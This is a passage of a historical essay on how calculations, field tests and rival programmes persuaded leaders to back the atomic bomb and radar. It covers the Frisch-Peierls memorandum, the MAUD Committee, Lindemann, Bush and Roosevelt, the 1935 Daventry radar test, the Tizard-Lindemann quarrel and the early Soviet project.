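Mark Chadwick traces the 10-barn figure to a measurement made in Paris, which counted every kind of collision in natural uranium and not just fission. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, argues that the choice was reasonable at the time. But the American physicist Merle Tuve had already measured fission in natural uranium with fast neutrons, and his result implied about 0.4 barns for uranium-235, which was about three times too low. Tuve's result appeared in a 1939 paper by Niels Bohr and John Wheeler that Frisch and Peierls knew, though they seem to have missed that part of it. With his figure, the Birmingham method gives a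 critical mass of roughly nine tonnes, which is very unlikely to have prompted an urgent memorandum to the government.

Luck played some part, but the conclusion survived the error because it never depended on the exact mass. The government needed to know whether an aircraft could carry the bomb and whether a factory could make the material in time. An aircraft could carry the true critical mass of 46 kg as easily as the estimated 600 grams. The error mattered more for the factory. Frisch and Peierls described a plant of 100,000 tubes that would produce 100 grams a day. At that rate, making a critical mass would take six days by their estimate and 460 days by the true figure, which is slow but still within the length of the war.

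They also told their readers where the calculation was weak. In the part written for officials, they called the critical size "the only uncertainty" and proposed separating a small amount of uranium-235 to settle it. A sceptic could therefore start with a measurement before accepting or rejecting the whole argument.

### The MAUD Committee

The memorandum was a technical paper of about seven pages and a three-page summary with no mathematics. In the summary, Frisch and Peierls claimed that the bomb would have the power of only 1,000 tons of dynamite, which would probably destroy the centre of a big city. They added that wind would spread the radioactivity and kill civilians, which might make the bomb unsuitable "for use by this country". They had no information that Germany was working on such a bomb, but the relevant physics was public. They argued that no shelter would protect a city and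 that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one, so they wanted production to start as soon as possible.

*The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) traces the document's route. Frisch and Peierls gave it to Marcus Oliphant, head of their department, who sent it to Sir Henry Tizard, chairman of the committee that had backed radar. Tizard asked the physicist George Thomson to convene a group. As refugees, Frisch and Peierls could not sit on a committee considering their own idea, so Thomson made them consultants.

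The group became the MAUD Committee. The name came from a telegram in which Bohr mentioned Maud Ray, a former governess of his children, and someone took her name for a code. The universities of Birmingham, Liverpool, Oxford and Cambridge did the committee's research and at first paid for it themselves. Government contracts worth about £7,500 followed in September 1940.

The committee spent most of its time looking for errors in the estimate. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, remembered Tuve's measurement and saw that 10 barns must be too high. He also suspected that Tuve's value was too low, since it was much smaller than the physical size of the nucleus. He started a programme at Liverpool, which included Frisch, to measure the cross-section again. At Oxford the refugee physicist Franz Simon designed a plant that would separate the isotopes by pumping uranium gas through fine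 metal gauze. It would cover 40 acres and use 60,000 kilowatts. When the American chemist George Kistiakowsky argued that such a bomb would waste most of its energy heating air, Geoffrey Taylor, an expert on fluids, worked out how the blast would spread.

The MAUD Committee (1941) reported in July that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now judged that a bomb containing about 25 lb (11 kg) of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant making a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost about £5 million. Imperial Chemical Industries, which the committee had consulted, expected to have enough uranium-235 for one bomb by the end of 1943.

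The committee admitted that nobody could test the principle on a small scale, because less than a critical mass would not explode. But it was sure that no likely error in the critical size would change its conclusion. Its most likely value was 9 kg and its pessimistic one was 43 kg, which was close to the true figure. Its cost estimate of £5 million, or about $20 million, was much further off and far too low, as the Americans eventually spent about $2 billion on the whole project.

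### Lindemann's odds

The MAUD report reached Churchill through Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist who had been his friend since the 1920s and became Lord Cherwell in 1941. Lindemann or a representative normally attended the MAUD meetings, so he knew the work well. Churchill regularly sent him the request "Prof 10 lines please", and Lindemann wrote him more than 2,000 memos during the war (Ruane 2022). On 27 August 1941, Lindemann summarised the MAUD report in one of these memos.

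Lindemann told Churchill that the people working on the bomb put the odds at ten to one on success within two years. He himself would not go beyond two to one against, or even money, a chance of between one in three and one in two. He still urged the prime minister to approve the project because of the threat from Germany. In a passage quoted in the Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons*, he wrote that it would be unforgivable to let the Germans build the bomb first and win the war, or "reverse the verdict after they had been defeated".

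This argument was well suited to Churchill, who could not check the physics. Even a one-in-three chance of a decisive weapon was easily worth £5 million. Lindemann only had to persuade Churchill that the chance of a working bomb was too large to leave to Hitler. By giving his own odds beside the scientists' much higher ones, he also showed that he had discounted their enthusiasm.

Three days later, on 30 August, Churchill wrote to the Chiefs of Staff that he was "personally quite content with existing explosives" but that "we must not stand in the path of improvement". He wanted them to act as Lindemann proposed, with Sir John Anderson as the minister in charge. The project took the cover name Tube Alloys, and Churchill did not tell the War Cabinet about it.

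Churchill was unusually easy to persuade about nuclear weapons. In 1924, after a week's work with Lindemann, he had published an article asking whether a bomb "no bigger than an orange" might one day blast a township. In 1931 they wrote that nuclear energy certainly existed and that only the match to light the bonfire was missing. Graham Farmelo, in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*, judges that no other leader was better prepared for nuclear weapons. Lindemann's ten-line minute followed seventeen years of conversation between the two men, which is one reason to doubt that it would have persuaded a different prime minister.

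After Hiroshima, Churchill wrote that without Lindemann he would not have "turned on the full power of the State". This overstates what he did in 1941. Tube Alloys never had anything like that level of support, and Britain could not have built the plants without crippling other war work.

Churchill's trust in Lindemann soon misled him. When Roosevelt suggested in October 1941 that the two countries work together, Lindemann wanted the bomb to be British. Churchill followed him, agreeing to exchange views but keeping the project separate. Ruane argues that most other government scientists would have called Lindemann far too optimistic about Britain's chances of building the bomb alone, but Churchill did not ask them. A year later the Americans no longer needed an equal partner. MAUD's mistake about the critical mass had done no harm, but its underestimate of the cost probably did, since a £5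 million plant looked like something Britain could build by itself.

### Bush goes to the president

Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, received a draft of Britain's MAUD report in July 1941 from his organisation's London office. He had just read a disappointing report on uranium from the American National Academy of Sciences. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the British report was influential because it contained plans for a bomb and because Bush, his deputy James Conant and Roosevelt respected the scientists who produced it.

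Conant had wanted to shelve work on uranium until after the war. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him telling colleagues in September that they had now shown him plans for "a definite, highly effective weapon", and that if anyone was going to make one, America had to be first. He also credited a proposal from Ernest Lawrence, a Berkeley physicist, to use plutonium, so the British estimate was not the only thing that changed his mind.

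Bush asked the Academy for another review, under the physicist Arthur Compton, and told it to check the critical mass and the destructive power. Without waiting for the answer, he met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace at the White House on 9 October 1941 and summarised the British findings. In a note to Conant, Bush recorded that he had described a plant costing many times as much as a large oil refinery. He also recorded warning them that the forecast rested mainly on calculation, with some laboratory work, and that he could not promise success.

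Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible, but only on research and development. Bush was to find out whether a bomb could be built and how much it would cost. He could discuss construction with the Army, but he needed Roosevelt's permission to start production. Roosevelt said he could find the money and asked for a draft letter to the British government. He also limited discussion of policy to himself, Wallace, Bush, Conant, the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff. Two days later he wrote to Churchill proposing that they "correspond or converse" about the work of the MAUD Committee.

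As after Sachs's visit in 1939, Roosevelt's first step cost little and could be reversed. This time, though, he gave the job to Bush, who wanted it and had the contracts, staff and access to continue. Roosevelt only had to decide whether Bush should find out if the bomb was possible, and Bush's doubts were a reason to approve the inquiry.

### Two to a hundred kilograms

Compton's National Academy of Sciences committee reported on 6 November 1941 that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kg of uranium-235 (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). The range was wide because the fission cross-section was still uncertain. The committee used two values, 3 barns and 0.5 barns, and thought the higher one more likely, but the true value is between the two.

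The estimate of the bomb's size had a fifty-fold range, which might have made a president lose interest. Compton's committee explained in one sentence that the exact size was not "one of major importance" because a larger bomb would also destroy more, so the bomb was worth having at any size in the range.

The Americans expected less blast than the British did. They thought much of the energy would go into heat, and estimated the damage as equivalent to about 30 tons of TNT per kilogram of uranium-235, compared with about 160 implied by the MAUD figures. They also expected the project to take longer and cost more, but still recommended going ahead.

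| | Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | MAUD Committee, July 1941 | Compton's committee, November 1941 | Hiroshima bomb, August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium in the bomb | About 1 kg | 11 kg | 2–100 kg | About 64 kg, enriched |
| Damage or energy, in tons of explosive | 1,000 | 1,800 | About 30 per kg | Roughly 12,500–15,000 |
| Cost | "Not prohibitive" | £5 million for the plant | $50–100 million for the plant, about $30 million for the rest | About $2 billion for the whole project |
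| Time | Several months to separate the material | End of 1943 | Three or four years | Just under four years after Compton's report |

Compton's forecast of three or four years, which assumed "all possible effort", was the best in the table. His committee also proposed spending in stages, with some millions of dollars immediately to test separation equipment and measure small samples, and large sums only after the results were in.

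Bush took the report to Roosevelt on 27 November. Roosevelt replied with a handwritten note, now one of the project's best-known documents, that said "OK" and advised Bush to lock the papers in his own safe. Most historians date the note 19 January 1942 and connect it with Compton's report.

The note has no year, however, and Reed thinks the month might be "Jun" rather than "Jan". In the archive it is filed beside a letter of 17 June 1942 in which Bush sent the president an $85 million plan for pilot and production plants. If Roosevelt wrote the note in reply to that letter, he was responding to a much larger request. Reed also gives reasons to doubt the June date, including that Roosevelt had already written "OK" on the letter and had little need to send a second note. Under either date, the note is a poor choice for the turning point, since the official historians Richard Hewlett and Oscar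 Anderson place the basic decision at the meeting of 9 October 1941.

### Heisenberg and Speer

Germany had a similar estimate and did much less with it. Early in 1942 scientists working for the German army estimated that a bomb would need perhaps 10 to 100 kg of nuclear explosive. On 4 June Werner Heisenberg, the country's leading nuclear physicist and Peierls's former doctoral supervisor, spoke in Berlin to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, and a group of senior officers. Field Marshal Erhard Milch asked how large a bomb would have to be to destroy a city, and Heisenberg said about the size of a pineapple.

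Speer wrote in his memoirs that Heisenberg told him a bomb was possible in theory but would take at least two years to produce, even with full support. When Speer asked what the physicists needed, they requested a few hundred thousand marks and small quantities of steel and other metals. Surprised by how little this was, he offered one or two million marks, and gathered that they could not use more. He reported briefly to Hitler later that month. By the autumn the physicists were estimating three or four years, and Speer gave up on a bomb but kept a small reactor programme.

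Both men had reasons to tell the story this way after 1945. Speer could present himself as a sensible manager, and Heisenberg wanted people to think he had never pushed for a bomb. But the small German budget is documented.

Compton also forecast three or four years, so the date alone cannot explain the different responses. His committee said what the plants would cost, which methods looked adequate and what the government should pay for next. Heisenberg presented Speer with a distant possibility and asked for so little that the physicists seemed not to believe in it themselves. Speer was also harder to persuade because Germany was fighting on several fronts and he needed weapons for the coming year, while American leaders were preparing for a long war and had factories that no enemy could bomb.

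### The pull of war

The approach of war may have moved Roosevelt more than any estimate did. By October 1941 he had ordered the Navy to fire on German submarines, and an uncertain weapon looked far more attractive than it had in peacetime. Spending also rose quickly once the country was at war, which fits this explanation. On 18 December, eleven days after Pearl Harbor, Bush's organisation gave Lawrence $400,000 for one method of separation, more than the government had approved for all uranium work up to November. The contracts that Bush (1942) listed in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* the following March add up to about $2.6 million. The $85 million plan followed in June, and in December Bush wanted Roosevelt to ask Congress for at least $315 million.

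The war alone, however, had done little to advance uranium research before the summer of 1941. Europe had been at war for nearly two years and France had fallen, but Briggs's committee in America was still spending small sums. Britain, though under attack, spent only thousands of pounds until the MAUD Committee reported. Leaders in both countries acted within about three months of receiving a specific estimate, and Roosevelt gave his instructions two months before Pearl Harbor.

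Some of the later growth would probably have happened without Pearl Harbor, since Compton had planned for large spending once the first tests were done. Laboratory results were also improving. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb would be more powerful and need less material than he had thought in October. Bush admitted that he knew nothing about the enemy's programme and had taken no definite steps to find out. Roosevelt replied two days later that time was "very much of the essence".

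The feasibility estimate seems to have persuaded Roosevelt to let Bush investigate, but in October 1941 he kept the decision on production for himself. He approved the plants only after the United States had entered the war. Without Pearl Harbor, he might have kept Bush at the research stage for another year or more, and the first bomb would probably have come too late to be used in the war.

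## How a field test won backing for radar

Radar, which finds distant objects by picking up the radio waves they reflect, began with a few pages of arithmetic in January 1935. Researchers could test the central claim within weeks, using a BBC transmitter, an old bomber and a van in a field. Roosevelt and Churchill had to back the atomic bomb based on a calculation alone, because nobody could test a small one first.

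### A committee on air defence

Most British officials in the early 1930s thought nothing could stop a bombing raid. Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader and the strongest figure in the coalition government, told the public in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Existing methods gave two to four minutes' warning, far less than a fighter needed to take off and climb to a bomber's height, and the coastline was too long to patrol continuously. In night exercises in 1934, the attackers "destroyed" both the Air Ministry and the Houses of Parliament.

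Chaston (1997), in *Gentlemanly professionals within the Civil Service*, uses the officials' papers to trace what followed. In June 1934 A. P. Rowe, a scientist at the Air Ministry, collected its files on air defence and found only fifty-three. He warned Harry Wimperis, the ministry's director of scientific research, that Britain would probably lose any war that began in the next ten years unless scientists developed a new method of defence. That November Wimperis proposed a committee of outside scientists. Sir Hugh Dowding, the officer in charge of research, supported the idea, as did Lord Londonderry, the air minister, who also needed an answer for his critics in Parliament.

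Henry Tizard, the head of Imperial College in London, became chairman. He had long experience of aircraft research and of Whitehall, and later sent the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to the physicists who checked it. The other outside members were A. V. Hill, a physiologist and Nobel laureate who had worked on anti-aircraft gunnery in the First World War, and Patrick Blackett, a physicist and former naval officer. Wimperis represented the ministry and Rowe was secretary. The committee's task was to consider how far recent scientific advances could strengthen defence against hostile aircraft. It could consult any expert but depended on the Air Ministry for money.

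Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's friend and scientific adviser, wanted a more powerful committee outside the Air Ministry's control. He complained to Churchill that Tizard and Wimperis took Air Ministry salaries and that the other two members of Tizard's committee had never had anything to do with aeroplanes (letter summarised in Churchill Archives Centre, 1935). On 14 February 1935 Lindemann, Churchill and the senior Conservative Austen Chamberlain put their case to the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald. By Lindemann's account, MacDonald promised to get a quick report from Tizard's committee and then wind it up. The committee had met once and badly needed results.

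### From a death ray to an echo

In January 1935 Wimperis asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the government's radio research station at Slough, whether a "death ray" of radio waves could disable a pilot. Wimperis had already dismissed the idea, so he may only have wanted an expert to rule it out.

Watson-Watt gave the calculation to his assistant, Arnold Wilkins. The radar engineer Robert Hanbury Brown, in Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, describes the problem as warming a man by 2°C in ten minutes at a distance of 600 metres. For a man of 75 kg:

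heat needed ≈ 75 kg × 4,200 J/kg°C × 2°C ≈ 630,000 joules, or about 1 kilowatt for ten minutes

A man exposes roughly one square metre to the beam, while a sphere 600 metres in radius has a surface of 4.5 million square metres. A transmitter radiating in all directions would therefore need about 5 million kilowatts. An aerial that concentrated the power about 160 times would reduce this to about 30,000 kilowatts, but the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry radiated only 10 kilowatts. A metal aircraft would also shield its crew.

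Detecting an aircraft takes far less power than a death ray would, because a receiver can register an extremely weak signal. Watson-Watt and Wilkins later disagreed about who thought of using radio for detection. Watson-Watt said the idea came to him while he was drafting his reply on the death ray. Wilkins said that when Watson-Watt asked him what else might help the Air Ministry, he remembered Post Office engineers reporting that passing aircraft disturbed their radio reception. Bournemouth University's *Four Men of Vision* identifies a Post Office report on the subject, which makes Wilkins's version plausible.

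Austin (1999), in *Precursors to Radar*, reconstructs the second calculation. A metal wing 25 metres across behaves like a radio aerial tuned to a wavelength of 50 metres. Wilkins took a bomber 6 km up and 6 km away along the ground, which puts it 8.5 km from the transmitter. For each ampere of current in the transmitting aerial:

- the radio wave reaching the aircraft has a strength of about 14 millivolts per metre;
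- it drives a current of about 1.5 milliamperes in the wing;
- the wing re-radiates, and the wave returning to the ground has a strength of about 15 microvolts per metre.

Ordinary short-wave transmitters used about 15 amperes, which gives a field of some 230 microvolts per metre. Watson-Watt lowered this to about 100 after generous allowances for losses, which existing receivers could still easily detect. He was nervous that he and Wilkins might be wrong by a factor of ten, "but even that would not be fatal". Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass also left room for a large error.

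In a memorandum of 12 February, Watson-Watt also explained how to find an aircraft's position. A transmitter would send very short pulses, and an operator would time the echo:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

Measurements from three stations would give a position on the map. His laboratory already used pulses in this way to measure the height of electrically charged layers in the upper atmosphere. He pointed out that this made it the best place to do the work.

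### The test near Daventry

Tizard, Wimperis and Sir Christopher Bullock, the Air Ministry's senior civil servant, questioned Watson-Watt over lunch at a London club on 14 February, the day Lindemann and Churchill saw the prime minister. Wimperis asked Dowding for £10,000 the next day, but Dowding wanted a demonstration first. Wimperis told him that he and Tizard had enough confidence in Watson-Watt to think one unnecessary, but Dowding controlled the money. Austin writes that Dowding released the money before the test, but Wimperis's diary records the promise of funds on 28 February, two days after the test.

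Watson-Watt agreed to the test on the condition that detecting the aircraft would count as a success but missing it would not count against him, since the hurried, borrowed equipment could fail for many reasons. This was scientifically reasonable, but it left Dowding with a test that could not disprove the idea. Watson-Watt also arranged for the bomber to trail a long aerial to make a strong reflection more likely.

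On 26 February 1935, a Heyford bomber flew up and down the beam of the Daventry transmitter, which broadcast on a wavelength of 49.8 metres, almost exactly the one in the calculation. Wilkins had set up two aerials in a field near Weedon, about 10 km from the transmitter, and connected them so that signals directly from Daventry cancelled out. Waves reflected from an aircraft arrived at a different angle, so they did not cancel and moved a spot of light on a cathode-ray tube.

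The pilot, who did not know the purpose of the flight, began too far to the east, and nothing appeared on the screen. On the next run, according to IET Archives' *80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015), the observers saw what Wilkins called a "rhythmic beating", and they saw it again on the following run. They estimated they had followed the bomber for about 8 miles. The spot on the screen, normally an eighth of an inch long, stretched to as much as an inch and a quarter.

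The pilot's mistake made the test more convincing, because the signal was absent when the aircraft was off course and present when it flew down the beam. Without that contrast, a sceptic might have suspected a fault or a trick, since Watson-Watt controlled the equipment and the rules. Rowe reported that Watson-Watt had proved radio detection "beyond doubt".

He had proved only a narrow point. The transmitter sent a continuous wave instead of pulses, so the equipment could not measure an aircraft's distance. It could not give height or direction either. A radio signal also weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so the power of an echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. Other things being equal, an aircraft at 80 miles returns a ten-thousandth of the power that it returns at 8. And nobody knew whether the Royal Air Force could use the information in time. Demonstrations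 often don't show whether a technology is useful. The film of a V-2 launch that Hitler watched in 1943 showed that the rocket could fly, but not whether it was worth building.

### Who had seen what

Only Watson-Watt, Wilkins and Rowe watched the screen. The fourth man on the site was a driver, according to Scanlan's *Chain Home Radar*. No minister or senior officer was there, so most of those who backed radar relied on Rowe's word and their opinion of Watson-Watt.

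| Person | What he knew of radar | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| A. P. Rowe, committee secretary | Watched the screen | Reported success |
| Henry Tizard, chairman | Memorandum, lunch with Watson-Watt, Rowe's report | Backed further experiments |
| Harry Wimperis, director of research | The same | Asked for £10,000 |
| Sir Hugh Dowding, research chief | Watson-Watt's explanation of the test, news of the result | Promised the money |
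| Lord Londonderry, air minister | What his officials told him | Defended the committee to Baldwin |
| Stanley Baldwin, Conservative leader | Reports at second hand | Asked Tizard to keep him informed |

This was a weak form of independent review. Tizard later admitted that no member of his committee had made a special study of radio. Chaston argues that they showed Watson-Watt the courtesy customary among gentlemen of their profession, and that they could have demanded a stricter test if they had seriously doubted him. Pressure from Lindemann and Churchill gave them a reason not to demand one. The test persuaded Dowding because he had set the condition himself, and he told Wimperis he could have all the money he wanted "within reason".

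The test also saved the committee. On 27 February, the government named the committee's members in the Commons and said that it had invited Lindemann several weeks before (Hansard, 1935). MacDonald and Baldwin then created a separate sub-committee of the Committee of Imperial Defence to deal with the politics of air defence. It met from April under the Conservative minister Sir Philip Cunliffe-Lister, while Tizard's group continued as the technical committee.

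### From an echo to a defence

Watson-Watt's team began work in May 1935 at Orford Ness, on the Suffolk coast. By late June, according to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*, they could detect a flying boat at 17 miles, and soon afterwards they extended the range to 40 miles. That gave almost eleven minutes' warning, but the air force wanted a range of 100 miles.

In December the government agreed to pay for a chain that would begin with five stations. Bournemouth University's *Work at Bawdsey Manor* gives the Treasury's allocation as £1 million, which looks high for five stations. Within ten months of the test, the work begun with Dowding's £10,000 had grown into a building programme. The network, called Chain Home, had 20 stations on the south and east coasts when it came into full operation at Easter 1939.

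Radar stations could locate bombers, but the air force still had to get fighters to them. Tizard saw this earlier than most. In early 1936 his committee recommended frequent interception exercises, but Cunliffe-Lister, now Lord Swinton and air minister, struck this from a report. By June, Rowe was so frustrated that he suggested to Tizard giving Churchill the material for a scandal, since Britain had never held a full-scale trial of its air defences.

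The Air Staff gave way that July and chose the fighter station at Biggin Hill, in Kent. The exercises ran into 1937 and used no radar. Officers gave the controllers the kind of positions that radar might eventually provide, and the controllers used them to direct fighters towards the "enemy" by radio.

Early interceptions often failed because controllers had to calculate a meeting point while the bombers kept moving. Tizard suggested a simple rule. The controller drew a line between the fighter and the bomber, measured the angle between that line and the bomber's course, and sent the fighter off at the same angle to the line. The line and the two courses formed a triangle with two equal sides, so both aircraft had the same distance to fly to the point where their courses met. A faster fighter would get there first and could wait. If the bomber turned, the controller drew a new line.

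Controllers could only guide a pilot close to a bomber, and he then had to spot it himself. According to Bournemouth University's *The Magnetron*, Tizard worried in 1936 that Chain Home would not be enough at night or in bad visibility, and a team began building radar sets small enough for aircraft. Those sets were still not good enough when German bombers switched to night raids in 1940.

Reports from several stations also disagreed with one another. In 1937, Watson-Watt set up a group to work on this problem with the air force. Its solution was a "filter room", where staff compared the reports and settled on one position before passing it to the fighter controllers. *Radar Saves The Day*, in Invention & Technology, describes how, by August 1940, women were moving markers across a large map table while controllers sent up Spitfires and Hurricanes. Biggin Hill and the filter room did at least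 as much for the defence as the test near Daventry, but are far less well known.

### Germany and the United States

Other countries had radar too. In Germany, Rudolf Kühnhold developed a set called Freya between 1933 and 1936, at first to find ships. It was mobile, worked on a much shorter wavelength than Chain Home and gave sharper bearings. Chaston, drawing on an earlier history, suggests that the British stations were a national success but a technological failure compared with the German ones. But the German air force expected to fight over other countries, and did not link its radars to a national system of fighter control until British raids gave it a reason to.

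American leaders saw what radar could do more directly than British ministers had in 1935. Harry Woodring, the Secretary of War, watched an Army set find a bomber at night in May 1937, and the Army got more money for radar. But no foreign bomber could then reach an American city, and the Army entered the war without a working radar network. On 7 December 1941, a radar on Oahu detected the Japanese aircraft more than 100 miles from Pearl Harbor. The operators telephoned a report, but an inexperienced lieutenant assumed the aircraft were American bombers due that morning.

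The comparison suggests that Britain's advantage came largely from its sense of vulnerability. A successful demonstration will usually get an inventor money for more equipment, but reorganising an air force around that equipment takes a much stronger motive. Britain already had that motive before radar existed, because it feared bombing.

### The quarrel between Tizard and Lindemann

Baldwin became prime minister in June 1935 and offered Churchill a seat on the political sub-committee, hoping to quieten him. Churchill accepted on condition that he could still criticise the government and that Lindemann joined Tizard's committee. Lindemann had spent months trying to have that committee abolished, although he and Tizard had been friends since their student days in Berlin and Tizard had helped him get his chair at Oxford.

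He arrived in July with two projects of his own, one to detect aircraft by the infrared radiation from their hot engines and the other to drop small bombs, hanging on wires from parachutes, in the path of approaching bombers. The committee funded both. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives' *JONES, Reginald Victor*, the physicist R. V. Jones worked on infrared from January 1936 until the project ended two years later.

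Tizard and Lindemann argued over priorities. Tizard wanted radar first, followed by practice in using it. Lindemann wanted more effort on his own projects, and he doubted radar partly because an enemy could jam it, a sound objection. Notes on the committee's October 1935 meeting record him trying to "crab" radar on these grounds. But by 1936 he was telling Churchill that only radar had made satisfactory progress, and he credited Watson-Watt, not the committee.

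In June 1936 Churchill circulated a paper attacking Tizard's committee for neglecting aerial mines. Ten days later Lindemann took Watson-Watt to tea with Churchill, and Watson-Watt complained about delays at the Air Ministry. Tizard was furious that Churchill had not come to him first. *Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee* quotes Tizard's letter to Lindemann, his old friend. Tizard wrote that he would enjoy working with him as a member of a team, but that "the only effect of your actions is to retard progress". Lindemann replied that the matter was too important for him to worry about anyone's pride.

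Rowe, Hill and Tizard shared Lindemann's anger at the Air Ministry's slowness, and Hill was ready to take his complaints to the newspapers. But Lindemann was now trying to enter Parliament as a critic of the government's air policy, so the committee could not trust him with its secrets. On 15 July the committee met to approve a report, and the argument grew so fierce that the secretaries had to leave the room. Hill and Blackett wrote to Swinton that they could not go on working with Lindemann.

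The Royal Society's *Correspondence with Philip Swinton (Lord Swinton)* (1936) shows that they resigned in August, not at once as the usual story has it. Swinton used three resignations as his reason for dissolving the committee on 3 September. He then re-formed it with Edward Appleton, a leading radio physicist, in Lindemann's place, so the committee finally had a member who could check Watson-Watt's work.

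Churchill never accepted that the committee had done well. In *Churchill's frustration with the Air Defence Research Committee* (1938), he told the new air minister that the committee's work was like a "slow-motion picture" and would produce nothing effective for two years. He was thinking mainly of weapons such as new shells. Two years and a month later the Battle of Britain began, with Chain Home in operation. Churchill's loyalty to Lindemann, which later helped Lindemann win his approval for an atomic bomb project, had made Churchill a poor judge of the most important defence project of the 1930s.

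### Snow and his critics

The quarrel became famous through C. P. Snow, a novelist and former scientific civil servant, who made it the centre of his 1960 Godkin Lectures at Harvard, published as *Science and Government*. In Snow's account, Tizard was right to choose radar, and Lindemann opposed him out of hatred and bad judgement. Snow thought Britain might have had no radar in 1940 if Churchill had come to power earlier and brought Lindemann with him. He concluded that governments make their most important scientific choices in secret, among a few men, and that they must never again give one scientist the influence Lindemann had over Churchill.

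Watson-Watt called this "nonsense" and said Lindemann had supported radar all along, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Radar Inventor Blasts Snow's Godkin Thesis On Tizard, Lindemann*. R. V. Jones argued in *The Times* that Lindemann's written minority report supported radar's high priority rather than objecting to it. Neither man was neutral, since Lindemann had encouraged Jones's career and had taken up Watson-Watt's complaints in 1936. But Jones was citing a document, while Snow had relied heavily on other people's recollections of what Lindemann said in meetings.

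According to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*, Snow conceded that Lindemann might have recognised radar's importance from the start, but maintained that Lindemann had almost fatally hampered it by putting his own gadgets first. A letter in American Heritage's *Whose Radar?* (2025) cites Tizard's biographer, Ronald Clark, who similarly thought that a victory for Lindemann would have left Britain with a stronger bomber force and a fatally weak Fighter Command.

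The timing counts against Snow's original version, because Dowding had released the money and the team had reached a range of 17 miles before Lindemann attended his first meeting. The milder charge is plausible but hard to measure. Infrared and aerial mines took some money and a great deal of the committee's time, yet construction of Chain Home continued throughout the quarrel. Chaston's less dramatic explanation fits the evidence better. Lindemann wanted results as badly as anyone, but he did not understand how committees worked and took every private disagreement to Churchill. Snow's warning about a single powerful adviser does not depend on Lindemann having been wrong about radar.

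### Mao and the Geiger counter

A demonstration can be much simpler than the one near Daventry and give leaders even less evidence for their decision. On 15 January 1955, Mao Zedong met other Chinese leaders to discuss atomic energy. By the usual Chinese account, the geologist Li Siguang brought a piece of uranium ore and the physicist Qian Sanqiang brought a Geiger counter, which clicked when he held it near the ore. Mao then ordered the country to develop a nuclear bomb, with or without Soviet help, according to SpaceDaily's *60 Years Since Launch of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program*.

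The clicking proved only that the rock was radioactive, not how much ore China had or how to enrich uranium or build a bomb. Still, the leaders needed something concrete. In a speech two weeks later, published in English by the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1955), Premier Zhou Enlai admitted that they had invited Li and Qian several times to explain the subject and had learned only to recognise the terms.

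Mao probably wanted a bomb before the demonstration, since he had asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev for nuclear weapons secrets in 1954. Khrushchev had refused, so it mattered a good deal to Mao that Li's ore was evidence China might not need foreign uranium. The larger commitment came in April 1956, when, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Circular concerning the Transfer of Cadres and Workers* (1956), the party's Central Committee ordered the transfer of technical and administrative staff to uranium prospecting, mining and other atomic work.

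## How rivals and sudden events changed minds

Watson-Watt had to arrange his own demonstration, and Mao's scientists brought theirs to the meeting. A rival country's success can make a demonstration unnecessary, because it shows even a leader who never understood the physics that the device can be built. Even the suspicion that a rival is making progress may persuade a leader to fund a doubtful technology. This works well when the suspicion is right but can waste a great deal of money when it is wrong.

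### Flerov's letter and Stalin's small programme

Georgy Flerov was a 29-year-old physicist whom the Soviet air force was training to work on bombers. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. By the usual account, he went into a university library early in 1942 to look for foreign physicists' responses to the discovery. He found none, and he saw that British and American journals had stopped publishing work on fission altogether. Flerov concluded that the physicists were secretly working on a bomb. Szilárd and others had campaigned for physicists to stop publishing so that the work would stay hidden, but the missing papers alerted Flerov to it.

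Flerov's inference was reasonable. If he had put the chance of a serious Western bomb project at one in ten, and thought such a silence five times as likely if the project existed, his odds would have risen from 1:9 to 5:9, or about 36 per cent. But the silence was evidence only that able physicists thought the subject worth hiding, so Flerov had to make the case for a bomb himself.

Georgy Flerov first wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*. Kurchatov did not reply. Flerov then wrote to Stalin, asking for a meeting on nuclear research and warning that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. Nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter.

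Stalin's government already had better evidence, because Soviet agents in London had obtained the MAUD Committee's findings in the autumn of 1941, soon after Churchill approved the British project. The findings had persuaded Churchill and Roosevelt to act within about three months, but the Soviet Union started no programme for a year. By several accounts, Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the documents were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste resources.

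*Unread Pages*, an anonymous Russian article in Military Review, dates the first Soviet government order on uranium to 28 September 1942 and another to 11 February 1943. Kurchatov then got his own laboratory. The Wilson Center Digital Archive attributes the programme to both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports, and it is unclear from the surviving records which mattered more.

The commitment was small, partly because the first order came as German troops were fighting their way into Stalingrad. In the spring of 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory still employed fewer than a hundred people. That September he wrote to Beria about the "colossal development" of the work abroad and pleaded for more support.

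### The decree of 20 August 1945

At the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945, Truman mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. Stalin, who knew about the American project from his spies, showed little interest. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, he signed a decree that transformed the Soviet atomic project.

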